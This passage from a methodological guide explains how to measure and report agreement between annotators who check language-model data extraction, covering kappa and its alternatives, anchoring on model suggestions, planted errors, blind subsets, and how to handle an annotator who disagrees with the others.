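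| | R1 and R2 (reconstruction) | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both "correct" | 499 | 459 |
| Only the first flagged | 39 | 39 |
| Only the second flagged | 4 | 4 |
| Both flagged | 0 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Specific agreement on "correct" | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Specific agreement on "wrong" | 0 | 0.65 |

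The invented pair would be far more useful for finding errors, but its PABAK is the same as the other pair's and its AC1 is slightly lower.

### Specific agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting specific agreement for each verdict. For "wrong", it is 2a / (2a + b + c), which is the same as F1. Here a is the number of items that both annotators flagged, and b and c are the numbers that only the first or only the second flagged. For "correct", it is 2d / (2d + b + c), where d is the number of items that neither flagged.

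The argument for using both is that a single figure covering the two verdicts mostly reflects agreement on the common one and can hide how well annotators agree on the rare one. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, illustrates this with two obstetricians who classify recordings of babies' heartbeats. They agree on 85% of the recordings, as A and B did on the lease fields. But the obstetricians' specific agreement on "abnormal" is 80%, while A and B's on "wrong" was 57%.

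Specific agreement on "wrong" also stays the same if someone adds thousands of obviously correct entries to the check, because its formula leaves out entries that both annotators approved.

Neither figure corrects for chance, which hardly matters for a rare verdict but matters a great deal for a common one. Unrelated verdicts would have given R1 and R2 a specific agreement of only about 0.01 on "wrong", but 0.96 on "correct", the same as they actually reached. The figure for the rare verdict can also rest on very few items. If R1 had flagged all four nodes that R2 flagged, specific agreement on "wrong" would have risen only from 0 to 0.19, because R1's other flags would still have had no match. Readers therefore need to see the number of flags beside the percentage.

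### When kappa has no value

If both annotators give every item the same verdict, such as "correct", Po and Pe are both 1 and kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. This is likely to happen often with good extractors, especially when a project calculates kappa separately for each field.

Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, compared four language models that extracted details of brain stimulation from 67 registered trials in Parkinson's disease. Kappa is calculated the same way for models as for human annotators. Every model that gave an answer called the stimulation "non-invasive" in every trial. Young and colleagues reported 100% agreement and an undefined kappa, which they deliberately did not record as 1.

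They were right not to, because annotators who all use one label haven't shown that they would recognise a case that needed the other. One trial did combine non-invasive stimulation with a surgically implanted device, and all four models missed it, although each quoted the sentence that mentioned the device. Average accuracy on this field was still 96.6%, with an F1 score of about 0.98 for "non-invasive" and zero for "invasive".

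Two human annotators, both study authors, also coded 20 of the trials and agreed on every label. Kappa was undefined for two fields because only one label occurred in each. For invasiveness, kappa was 1 because the sample included the single invasive trial. A random sample of 20 would have included that trial only about 30% of the time, and without it kappa would have been undefined for this field too. If one annotator had coded that trial as non-invasive, kappa would have been zero, with 95% agreement.

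One item also decided the result for another field, which recorded whether a trial used brain stimulation at all. Three models answered "yes" for 66 trials and "unknown" for the same remaining one, while Meta's Llama-4-Maverick answered "yes" for all 67. Across the six pairs of models, agreement averaged 99.3% and kappa averaged 0.50. The three pairs without Llama agreed perfectly and scored 1. The three with Llama scored 0, because kappa is always zero when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other does not. The published accuracy of 98.9% corresponds to three errors in 268 answers, so Llama's "yes" must have been correct and the three models that agreed perfectly must all have been wrong about that trial.

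### Adding suspected errors to the sample

A random overlap may contain too few errors to show whether annotators recognise them. Many projects therefore use an enriched sample, which includes extra items that a model or a rule has marked as suspicious. Enrichment can raise kappa even when the annotators are no more accurate. The two people who catch 80% of errors would have a kappa of 0.22 on a random sample with 1% errors, but 0.63 on an enriched sample with 50% errors.

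Enrichment doesn't always raise kappa. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen language models answer clinical questions and support each claim with quotes from medical guidelines. One of the fourteen, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also judged whether the quotes supported the claims. To test this judge, two of the study's authors independently checked 70 claims against their quotes, without seeing its verdicts. The sample contained 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 70 (91.4%), with a kappa of 0.853.

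Across all 7,049 claims with verified quotes, the judge placed only 1.7% in neither group, compared with 14% of the sample. The published tables contain enough information to work out how often the annotators disagreed within each group:

| Judge's verdict | Share of all claims | Share of the sample | Disagreements between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 55% | 43% | 0 of 30 |
| Partially supported | 43% | 43% | 3 of 30 |
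| Neither | 1.7% | 14% | 3 of 10 |

Weighting each group by its share of all claims raises agreement to about 95% and kappa to about 0.90, if the sampled claims were typical of their groups. Enrichment lowered kappa here because it gave extra weight to the claims on which the annotators disagreed most, while the other two labels were common enough to keep chance agreement low.

However, weighting can't supply information that the sample lacks. Neither annotator called any of the 60 fully or partially supported claims unsupported. But even if each would do so for 1% of such claims, independently of the other, a sample of 60 would contain no such verdict about 30% of the time. Among thousands of claims there would be many of these mistaken verdicts, and kappa for "unsupported" against everything else would be about 0.44 instead of 0.80. So although enriched samples are good for testing whether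 annotators recognise errors, they give poor estimates of how often annotators flag correct claims.

A project can cover both by drawing a random sample and a separate set of suspected errors, then mixing them so that annotators can't tell which set an item came from. The report should give separate results for the two sets or state the weights used to combine them.

### What to report

Researchers should report the full table of counts first, because readers can calculate percent agreement, kappa, PABAK, AC1 and specific agreement from it, but can't recover the table from any one of them. With three annotators, they should give a table for each pair. They should also report percent agreement, kappa and specific agreement for each verdict beside the table. If kappa is undefined, they should say so and name the verdict that everyone gave. If they average kappa over many fields, they should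 also state how many fields they left out because kappa was undefined.

A report can also include PABAK or AC1 if readers in the field expect them, but neither should replace kappa or specific agreement. For the nodes that R1 and R2 checked, it would be enough to write: "R1 flagged 39 of 542 nodes and R2 flagged 4, with none in common. Agreement was 92.1% and kappa −0.01. Specific agreement was 0.96 on 'correct' and 0 on 'wrong'."

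## How seeing the model's answer changes verdicts and agreement

When two annotators both mark an entry correct, each may have found the value in the lease, or each may have just read the model's answer and thought it plausible. Kappa uses only the verdicts, so it can't distinguish these cases. Verification makes the second case more likely because both annotators start from the same answer.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an uninformative number can pull people's estimates towards it, an effect they called anchoring. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely too heavily on a suggestion because a machine made it. The two are hard to separate when annotators check extracted data, and both lead annotators to accept wrong entries.

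### When anchoring raises kappa

Anchoring can lower or raise kappa, depending on whether the annotators miss the same errors. Suppose the model fills in 200 lease fields and gets 40 wrong. Twenty of the errors are obvious, such as a misspelt tenant's name, and the other 20 are plausible, such as a notice period of "three months" that a later clause changes. The table compares three ways of working.

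In the first case, the annotators extract each value without seeing the model's entry, and any value that differs from the model's counts as a flag. Each annotator catches 90% of the obvious errors and half of the plausible ones, and wrongly flags 2% of the correct entries. In the second case, they see the entries, and each approves a random half of them without checking. In the third case, they check every entry, but the displayed answer is so convincing that each catches only 5% of the plausible errors. Within each group of entries, one annotator's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

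| Way of working | Errors each annotator catches | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's entry hidden | 28 of 40 | 90% | 0.62 |
| Entry shown, half approved without checking | 14 of 40 | 90% | 0.28 |
| Entry shown, plausible errors convince both | 19 of 40 | 94% | 0.70 |

When annotators are careless at random, percent agreement stays the same but kappa falls sharply, so a project that reports kappa has some chance of noticing the problem. When the model's errors are convincing, both figures rise even though annotators catch a third fewer errors. Someone comparing the first and third rows by kappa alone would therefore choose the worse method.

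### Emissions figures checked by 2,784 people

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people catch different kinds of error when they can see the answer. The researchers hired 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, which let them choose the errors.

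They scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value and three with a correct one. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as another year's figure. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. For example, a value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

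Participants were even worse at judging one correct value, from a table by the phone company BlackBerry. To recognise it as correct, they had to know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it. The rest rejected it even though they believed it came from an AI, so deference to the AI can't explain all the mistakes.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no group that worked without the suggested values. It therefore shows how often people miss errors during verification, but not how many they would have avoided by extracting the values themselves. Someone who doesn't understand a rule may break it with or without a suggested value. The 31% also probably comes from a single table, the one from the airline JetBlue, because accuracy was very low on only two of the ten tables and the suggested value for the other, BlackBerry's, was correct.

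Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they flagged an error. They flagged fewer values, both wrong and correct, than the other half. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for participants' characteristics. It may also come partly from the BlackBerry table, where flagging less often helped. In a real check, the extra typing would probably save some work on false flags but let more errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the entries and another correct them, so that flagging takes no more effort than approving.

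A survey measured 1,230 participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task. The more sceptical participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also flagged more correct values, so a sceptical annotator may disagree with colleagues for a good reason. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that a few early errors won't make annotators more vigilant.

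These percentages are from the 2025 preprint. Beck and colleagues published the study in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, with the same number of participants and the same main findings.

### Agreement on the wrong verdict

If an annotator catches 31% of rule errors, two people working separately will both catch one 0.31 × 0.31 = 9.6% of the time. Both will miss it 0.69 × 0.69 = 47.6% of the time. They therefore agree in 57% of cases, and in about five out of six of those they agree on the wrong verdict. The same calculation for the other entries gives:

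| Entry | Annotators who judge it correctly | Pairs that agree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the digits | 82% | 70% | 5% |
| Value from the wrong cell | 77% | 65% | 8% |
| Error that breaks a rule | 31% | 57% | 83% |
| BlackBerry's correct value | 21% | 67% | 93% |

Pairs of annotators agree slightly more often about BlackBerry's value than about a value from the wrong cell. But nearly all their agreements about BlackBerry's value are wrong, while they are nearly always right when they agree about the value from the wrong cell.

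The calculation applies to two participants drawn at random to judge one entry. When the same two people judge many entries, their mistakes may be related. If A and B both learned the wrong rule about notice periods, they will agree on the wrong verdict almost every time the rule applies. Agreement statistics mostly detect random errors. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people make more systematic errors when they correct a machine's output and more random ones when they work from scratch.

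Adding a third annotator and taking the majority verdict would catch only 23% of rule errors, compared with 31% for one annotator alone. Majority voting helps only when annotators are usually right, and they usually miss these errors. If the company instead rechecked every entry that anyone had flagged, it would find 52% of rule errors with two annotators and 67% with three, but it would also have more false flags to sort through.

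### How corrected output flatters a parser

Linguists faced the same problem long before language models. To build collections of grammatically labelled sentences, they often had people correct the output of a parser, a program that identifies which words in a sentence depend on which others. They then used the corrected sentences to measure parsers' accuracy.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how this affects the measurements. Their annotators were five students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with two months of training and several months of experience. They annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, and the researchers randomly assigned their roles for each sentence. One student labelled the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed the result. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser,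 and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers didn't know whether the labels came from a person or a program.

This produced three sets of reference answers. The table shows the percentage of words that each parser linked to the same word, and with the same type of relation, as in each set.

| Reference answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
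| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human reference, but each scored higher than the other when the reference was its own output corrected by people. Turbo's apparent error rate fell from 17.7% to 10.8% when it was scored this way. Averaged over the two parsers, apparent errors fell by about 36%. Each parser also scored slightly better against corrected output from the other parser than against the human reference, because the two made some of the same choices and the reviewers left them unchanged.

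Some of the gain may have been legitimate, since a reviewer can learn from a parser's correct answer. To check, the fifth student compared the reference answers wherever they differed, without knowing their source. The student preferred the human reference in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. This rose to 74% to 85% where a reviewer had approved a parser's answer that differed from both the other parser's answer and the human reference, and fell to 52% to 58% where both parsers had given the same answer. The human reference had an advantage, though, because two people had worked on it and only one had worked on each parser's output.

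The reviewers had to delete a mark beside each word to approve its labels. This was meant to stop them from overlooking mistakes, but the bias appeared anyway, so requiring a click on "correct" is unlikely to prevent it.

Seeing the model's answer can also raise agreement. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on the part of speech of 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output, which cut disagreement by about half. The 1993 team concluded that correcting the output also gave better labels, but label quality was lower in the 2016 experiment. Because higher agreement was compatible with either result, researchers in both experiments had to judge quality separately.

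### Suggestions from language models

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a similar comparison with language models, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, the annotators read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. For each quote, they chose all that applied from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote without help, and three other groups of five labelled it with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4. One group saw the suggestions as text, another as text that named AI as the source, and the third as labels already highlighted on the form.

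The researchers counted how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also gave:

| Annotators who had to give the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| all 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was most common when its labels were already highlighted, which is the closest of the three to a form that a model has filled in.

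Schroeder and colleagues then measured GPT-4's accuracy against the majority labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 when the annotators had worked without suggestions and 0.79 when they had seen GPT-4's text suggestions. For Llama 3.1, average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 after annotators saw Llama's suggestions. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the increase came entirely from changes in the human labels.

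The suggestions also changed how common one motive appeared to be in the conversations. Without them, the label for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 quotes, making it the rarest personal motive. With text suggestions from GPT-4, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common.

This doesn't show that the annotators' own labels were better. The task is subjective and had no answer key, and people choosing among 20 labels easily overlook one that a suggestion would bring to mind. But annotators rated the suggestions only a little better than "somewhat" helpful or accurate on average, which is hard to reconcile with majorities adopting more than 80% of them. They also became more confident but no faster, although they spent some of the extra time rating the suggestions.

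Experts can be affected as well, but the evidence is less clear. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators from the Global Terrorism Database to extract nine facts about each event from news reports, such as the location and the number of people killed. Suggestions from a model cut the time by 25%. Teams of experts also agreed more with each other when they had the suggestions, on all three measures and for all three ways of grouping the reports into events. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions helped.

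Anchoring would produce the same pattern. Gu and colleagues found the suggestions especially useful for groups of reports that the model had assembled, but many of those groups were invalid, so agreement on them is weak evidence of quality. Their view is better supported by the finding that experts who never saw the model's answers matched them more than 55% of the time, almost as often as they matched one another. Experts who did see the answers adopted about 68% of them, averaged over the nine facts. The two figures use different definitions of a match, but the gap suggests that seeing the answers influenced experts much less than in the New York experiment.

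### Two pathologists with and without a draft

The main evidence against a strong effect comes from *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract cancer data from 893 pathology reports at a hospital in Taiwan. Two pathologists separately edited the model's draft for every report, and a third settled their differences. The first two pathologists' average kappa was 0.844 across 41 fields with fixed categories.

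To test for anchoring, Chow and colleagues had the same two pathologists label 196 of the reports again without the draft. They compared kappa with and without the draft for 93 combinations of annotator, organ and field. The mean difference was 0.015 and the median was zero. Kappa was the same in 72 combinations, rose in 14 and fell in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the draft "does not systematically anchor annotators on the LLM's output".

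Their result makes it unlikely that the draft greatly inflated agreement, but it can't rule out a shift towards the model's answers. For example, both pathologists might record a tumour as grade 2 when working alone in ten reports where the draft has grade 3. If both write grade 3 because of the draft, they still agree on all ten and kappa hardly changes, but the model appears to be right about ten more reports.

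When a model is already good, a small change in the labels can distort its measured error rate without noticeably affecting kappa. Suppose a model gets 8% of fields wrong, and seeing the draft leads both pathologists to accept a third of those errors. Fewer than 3% of the labels change, but the apparent error rate falls from 8% to 5.3%. Chow and colleagues reported 92% accuracy on the hospital's reports, using reference labels that the pathologists made while they could see the draft.

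Using the same two pathologists in both conditions also weakens the test. It removes differences between annotators, but both had worked with the model's drafts on all 893 reports. They may have remembered some cases, or adopted the model's way of handling doubtful ones and kept using it without the draft. Both had also helped develop the system. Two other pathologists who had never seen a draft would have been a stronger comparison.

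The individual kappas are imprecise too, because 196 reports across ten organs give only about 20 per organ. The differences are listed separately for each annotator, but a kappa between two annotators has only one value, so these kappas probably compare each pathologist with something else, such as the final reference labels.

There is good evidence that the pathologists did not simply accept the model's answers. For distant metastasis, which records whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, the model matched the final labels in only 16.4% of cases. When a report gave no evidence of spread, the model followed a different convention from the pathologists, and they kept to their own. But this mistake recurred in most reports, so it was easier to notice than a single wrong grade would be.

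The data for a better test already exist. Chow and colleagues could count how often each pathologist's labels matched the draft on the 196 reports, first with the draft in view and then without it. They could also calculate the model's accuracy on those reports against both sets of labels. Similar accuracy figures would be much stronger evidence than an unchanged kappa.

### What the remedies cost

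A project can avoid anchoring by hiding the model's answers, or it can show them and measure the harm. The table gives rough times for one annotator to cover the 600 lease fields from the earlier example. Verification takes two minutes a field and independent extraction takes two minutes and 40 seconds, a difference that corresponds to the 25% saving Gu and colleagues found.

| Method | Annotator's time |
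|---|---|
| Verification only | 20 hours |
| Verification with 60 planted errors | 22 hours |
| Verification, plus 120 fields extracted blind | 25 hours |
| Independent extraction of every field | 27 hours |
| Independent extraction, then a second look at mismatches | 29 hours |

The times exclude preparation and adjudication. Independent extraction looks practical here because finding the right clause takes most of the time under either method. If independent extraction took six minutes a field, extracting everything would take 60 hours, while verification plus a blind subset would take 32. Timing ten leases with each method during the pilot would show which case applies.

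**Independent extraction** is the safest choice when the results will become an answer key for testing models, though people can still overlook or mistype things. The project also needs a rule for matching variants such as "3 months" and "three months". When an annotator's value differs from the model's, whoever settles the difference should see both values in random order, without being told which came from the model.

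**Revealing the model's answer afterwards** keeps the annotator's first judgement independent and can still expose human mistakes. The language-learning company Duolingo used this order to label short texts in 11 languages, as Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe in *WhoSaidIt*. Annotators decided what each text revealed about its speaker, for example whether the speaker was a parent or a vegetarian. The model's output was used only after their first judgement. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and changed the annotator's label only if clear evidence contradicted it.

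The model's answers were useful at that stage because annotators had missed many attributes. Gao and colleagues compared the company's older annotations with the revised ones. For eight of the nine labels, more than 90% of the attributes that had been marked were right, but the annotators had often found only about half of the attributes present. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since the team had chosen many texts on which the model and the older annotations disagreed. The study also can't show how much anchoring the procedure prevented, because no group saw the model's answers first. It has no figure for agreement between annotators because each language had only one main annotator.

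A project that uses this method should save both the first and the revised answers and calculate agreement from the first. It should also review a few cases where the annotator and the model gave the same answer, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any mistake they share.

**Planted errors** are wrong values that the project inserts among the real ones to see whether annotators flag them. They directly measure the share of errors that annotators catch, which kappa can't do. The project can later use that share to adjust the model's error rate for missed errors. If an annotator catches 42 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points.

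The choice of errors matters more than their number. If the company planted only misspelt names and swapped digits, it might measure something like the 82% in the emissions study and never learn that annotators were missing two thirds of the rule errors. Planted errors should therefore resemble the model's real mistakes and include notice periods that break a rule. As with shared items, the project should spread them over the whole check and not reveal which they are. They make errors more common in the sample, so the project has to leave them out when it calculates kappa. It also has to remove them from the final data.

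**A blind subset** is a random sample of items that someone extracts without seeing the model's answer. It lets you measure how much seeing that answer changes people's answers. In the simplest design, annotator A verifies 120 fields while seeing the model's answer, and annotator B extracts the same fields without seeing it. They swap roles halfway through so that a difference between the two annotators isn't mistaken for anchoring.

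The company then counts how often each annotator's final value matches the model's. Suppose both annotators match the model on most fields, but on 12 fields only the person who saw the model's answer matches it, and on 4 only the person who didn't. Seeing the answer raised the match rate by 8 fields out of 120, or 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 13, so a subset of this size can detect only a large shift.

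The company still has to find out who was right, so a third person should read the leases for those 16 fields without knowing which annotator had seen the model's answer. If the leases support the model's value on most of the 12, seeing the answer helped the annotators find correct values, and otherwise it misled them.

If a company only wants usable lease data, planted errors are probably the best check to add first, since they can show in two extra hours whether verification works at all. A blind subset is worth adding when the company plans to publish the model's accuracy or compare it with another model's, because even a small shift towards one model's answers can then change the result.

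### A comparison of two complete workflows

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), posted in June, is a protocol for comparing human and model-assisted data extraction for medical reviews, using 100 randomised trials from research on children in Canada. In one team, a person extracts the data, while in the other, a person prompts Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract them. A second person in each team then verifies the extracted data. Verifiers in both teams see an existing answer, so the design compares anchoring on a person's answer with anchoring on a model's. It doesn't measure what the verifiers would have found without seeing an answer.

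A senior researcher who doesn't know which team produced which data will compare the results and, where the teams differ, read the trial report to decide the correct answer. Nobody will check the answers on which the teams agree. This saves a great deal of work, because there are 4,400 main data points, but it will miss errors that both teams make.

Checking a random sample of the agreed answers would close most of this gap. If the senior researcher read the reports for 300 of them and found no errors, the error rate among agreed answers would probably be below 1%. If they found 15, the rate would be about 5%, and accuracy figures based only on the disagreements would miss a substantial share of the errors.

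## When one annotator disagrees with the others

Suppose the property company improves its instructions, and A, B and C then check the same 200 lease fields. A flags 40 fields and B flags 38, with 32 flags in common. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| **B** | 0.78 | – | 0.39 |
| **C** | 0.41 | 0.39 | – |

Kappa measures agreement between two annotators, so C's low values don't show whether C or the others are wrong. If A and B make the same mistake and C avoids it, C will have the lowest kappas in the team.

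### What can make someone an outlier

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three broad causes of disagreement: poor task design or careless work, ambiguous material, and real differences in perspective. When only one annotator disagrees with the others in an extraction check, the possible causes are more specific.

| Possible cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| C misread a rule | Disagreements concentrated in one field or one kind of clause |
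| C has a stricter threshold | C flags nearly everything A and B flag, and much more |
| The form recorded C's verdicts wrongly | Agreement jumps when someone reverses C's labels or shifts them by a row |
| C was tired or clicking through | Disagreements increase late in a session, with very short times or long runs of one verdict |
| C knows more, or less, about the subject | Disagreements concentrated in clauses that need legal or local knowledge |
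| C's items were harder | C shares different items with A than B does |
| Only C is checking carefully | C catches more planted errors, and the leases support C's flags |

The company can rule out that C disagreed more because C's items were harder, since all three annotators judged the same fields. A recording error takes only minutes to check. Occasional wrong clicks are a weaker explanation, because if C hit the wrong button on 1% of fields, that would produce only about two of C's 38 disagreements with A. Wrong clicks matter more when a project looks at single items. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) leaves out items with only three annotators, because one dissenting verdict may be a misclick. Two people who each misclick 1% of the time would both do so on only one item in 10,000.

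Timestamps can reveal careless work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators' scores for the same answer differed by more than two points in 8.36% of cases. In these cases, an annotator had often given several answers identical scores within a very short time, or had spent more than 1,000 seconds on an evaluation, when the average was about 150. The company should check A's and B's times too, since James points out that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

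The order in which the annotators checked the fields also helps explain the disagreements. If 8 of C's 38 disagreements with A came in the first 100 fields and 30 in the last 100, their agreement fell from 92% to 70%. If A and B also agreed less in the second half, the later fields were probably harder. If they didn't, C was probably getting tired or had started to apply a rule differently.

### Two annotators with 81% agreement

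The C in the matrix is erratic. A strict C could have the same percent agreement with A for a quite different reason.

| | Strict C | Erratic C |
|---|---|---|
| Fields C flagged | 70 | 40 |
| Flagged by both A and C | 36 | 21 |
| Flagged only by A | 4 | 19 |
| Flagged only by C | 34 | 19 |
| Flagged by neither | 126 | 141 |
| Percent agreement | 81% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Highest possible kappa | 0.63 | 1 |
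| Specific agreement on "wrong" | 65% | 53% |

As in the original lease check, different flag totals limit the maximum kappa. Annotator A flagged 20% of the fields and the strict C flagged 35%, so they had to disagree on at least 15%. Po therefore can't exceed 0.85. With Pe at 0.59, the highest possible kappa is (0.85 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.63. The erratic C flagged as many fields as A, so their totals allowed a kappa of 1.

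Some researchers report this maximum beside kappa, as in *Men Who Suffered Intimate Partner Violence*, a review of awareness campaigns. Here, C was stricter and made so many more flags than A that 30 of the 38 disagreements were unavoidable. Dividing 0.54 by 0.63 and reporting that the pair achieved 85% of the possible agreement would still be misleading, because the extra flags matter in practice. If C checks some leases alone, the company will get far more flags on those leases than A would have given it, and it needs to know whether they are right.

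The direction of the disagreements separates the two cases most clearly, because random slips are unlikely to go mostly one way. Between A and the strict C, 34 disagreements go one way and 4 go the other. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a million times. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* reports a similar imbalance in health records of heart attacks, where administrative and chart data disagreed in one direction in 4.92% of a random sample and in the other in 0.55%.

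The erratic C accepts 19 items that A flags and flags 19 that A accepts. Carelessness would produce an even split like this, but so could two misread rules. For example, C may be accepting notice periods that A flags and flagging start dates that A accepts. Counting the disagreements by field would show this. It would also help to give C some items a second time without saying so, because a careless annotator is more likely to change answers than one who has misread a rule.

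### Known answers and blind adjudication

None of these patterns shows whether the strict C is right. For that, the company needs evidence from outside the three sets of verdicts.

One way to judge a disagreeing annotator is to plant errors among entries known to be correct. Suppose there are 30 of each. If C flags 28 wrong entries and one correct entry, while A flags 17 wrong entries and one correct entry, C is the better checker. If both flag 28 wrong entries but C also flags nine correct ones, C is too strict. The known answers have to be beyond dispute. If whoever wrote them relied on a doubtful reading of the instructions, the test only measures which annotators share that reading.

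The other source is blind adjudication, in which someone reads the lease and decides without knowing who gave which verdict. In the strict version, the three annotators disagreed on 46 fields, and C alone flagged 31 of them. The adjudicator could judge those 46 in random order, mixed with 30 fields that everyone approved. Without those 30, the adjudicator would know that every item was in dispute and might look harder for errors. At two minutes each, the 76 fields would take about two and a half hours.

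Adjudication can change the error rate substantially. By majority vote, 40 of the 200 entries are wrong, or 20%. If the adjudicator upholds 25 of the 31 flags that only C raised and keeps the majority's other verdicts, the rate rises to 32.5%.

### R1 and R3

One of the three experts who checked a language model's labels in the scientific-trace study is a real outlier. In the reconstruction given earlier, R1 flagged all three nodes that R3 flagged, plus about 23 more. That overlap would occur by chance about once in 4,600 times.

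R1 and R3 had a kappa of only 0.197 on nodes, but that is the highest value possible given that R1 flagged 26 nodes and R3 flagged 3. All their disagreement on nodes comes from R1's additional flags. On edges, R1 shared 8 of R3's 14 flags and added about 35, for a kappa of 0.233 when 0.46 was possible. A stricter threshold alone would not explain the disagreement on edges, because R1 also passed six that R3 thought were wrong.

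R1 may have been too strict or may have noticed errors that R3 missed. The two may also have applied different rules. The labelling model had to support each label with an exact quote from the trace, but Ríos-García and colleagues kept labels whose quotes were inexact. Their automatic checks logged 6,549 inexact quotes for nodes and 14,200 for edges across the whole study. An expert who counted an inexact quote as an error would flag many more labels than one who checked only whether the label fitted.

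A fourth expert could settle the question by judging R1's 58 additional flags blind. If 20 of the 23 flags on nodes were justified, at least 5.5% of the nodes were wrong, but if only two were justified, the figure could be as low as 1.2%. The agreement statistics would be the same in both cases.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

When no adjudicator is available, a statistical method can estimate each annotator's accuracy from the verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for facts in patient records where nobody knew the true answer. With two labels, correct and wrong, the method estimates the share of all entries that are wrong, as well as the share of wrong entries each annotator flags and the share of correct entries each flags by mistake. It assumes that annotators make mistakes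 independently of one another, both among the correct entries and among the wrong ones.

Here are the strict C's verdicts together with A's and B's.

| Who flagged the field | Fields |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 123 |
| All three | 31 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 3 |
| Only A | 3 |
| Only B | 3 |
| Only C | 31 |

The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each field as a provisional answer. This makes 40 entries wrong.
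2. Work out each annotator's rates against those answers. C flagged 39 of the 40 wrong entries and 31 of the 160 correct ones.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each entry is wrong, given who flagged it.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting an entry with a 90% probability of being wrong as nine tenths of an error. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For the lease fields, the loop ends close to where it began, with about 39 wrong entries.

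| | Wrong entries flagged | Correct entries flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 2% |
| B | 88% | 2% |
| C | 97% | 20% |

These rates determine how much each verdict counts. A flag from A multiplies the odds that an entry is wrong by about 41, while a flag from C multiplies them by only 5. An annotator who overflags, as C does, is still useful. C lets so few errors through that its approval divides the odds by 27, while A's divides them by 14.

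The weighting can also overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1. Two mediocre annotators choose category 1 for an item and a better one chooses category 2:

| Annotator | Chooses 1 when 1 is right | Chooses 1 when 2 is right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Second | 65% | 30% | 1 |
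| Third | 90% | 20% | 2 |

If category 1 is right, the probability of these verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, and multiplying by the 20% prevalence gives 0.00975. The same calculation for category 2 gives 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The item therefore has an 11% probability of belonging to category 1, the majority's choice. An annotator who chose category 1 for 90% of items regardless of their content would have no influence on the result, because that verdict would be equally likely whichever category was right.

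### Why the method needs three annotators

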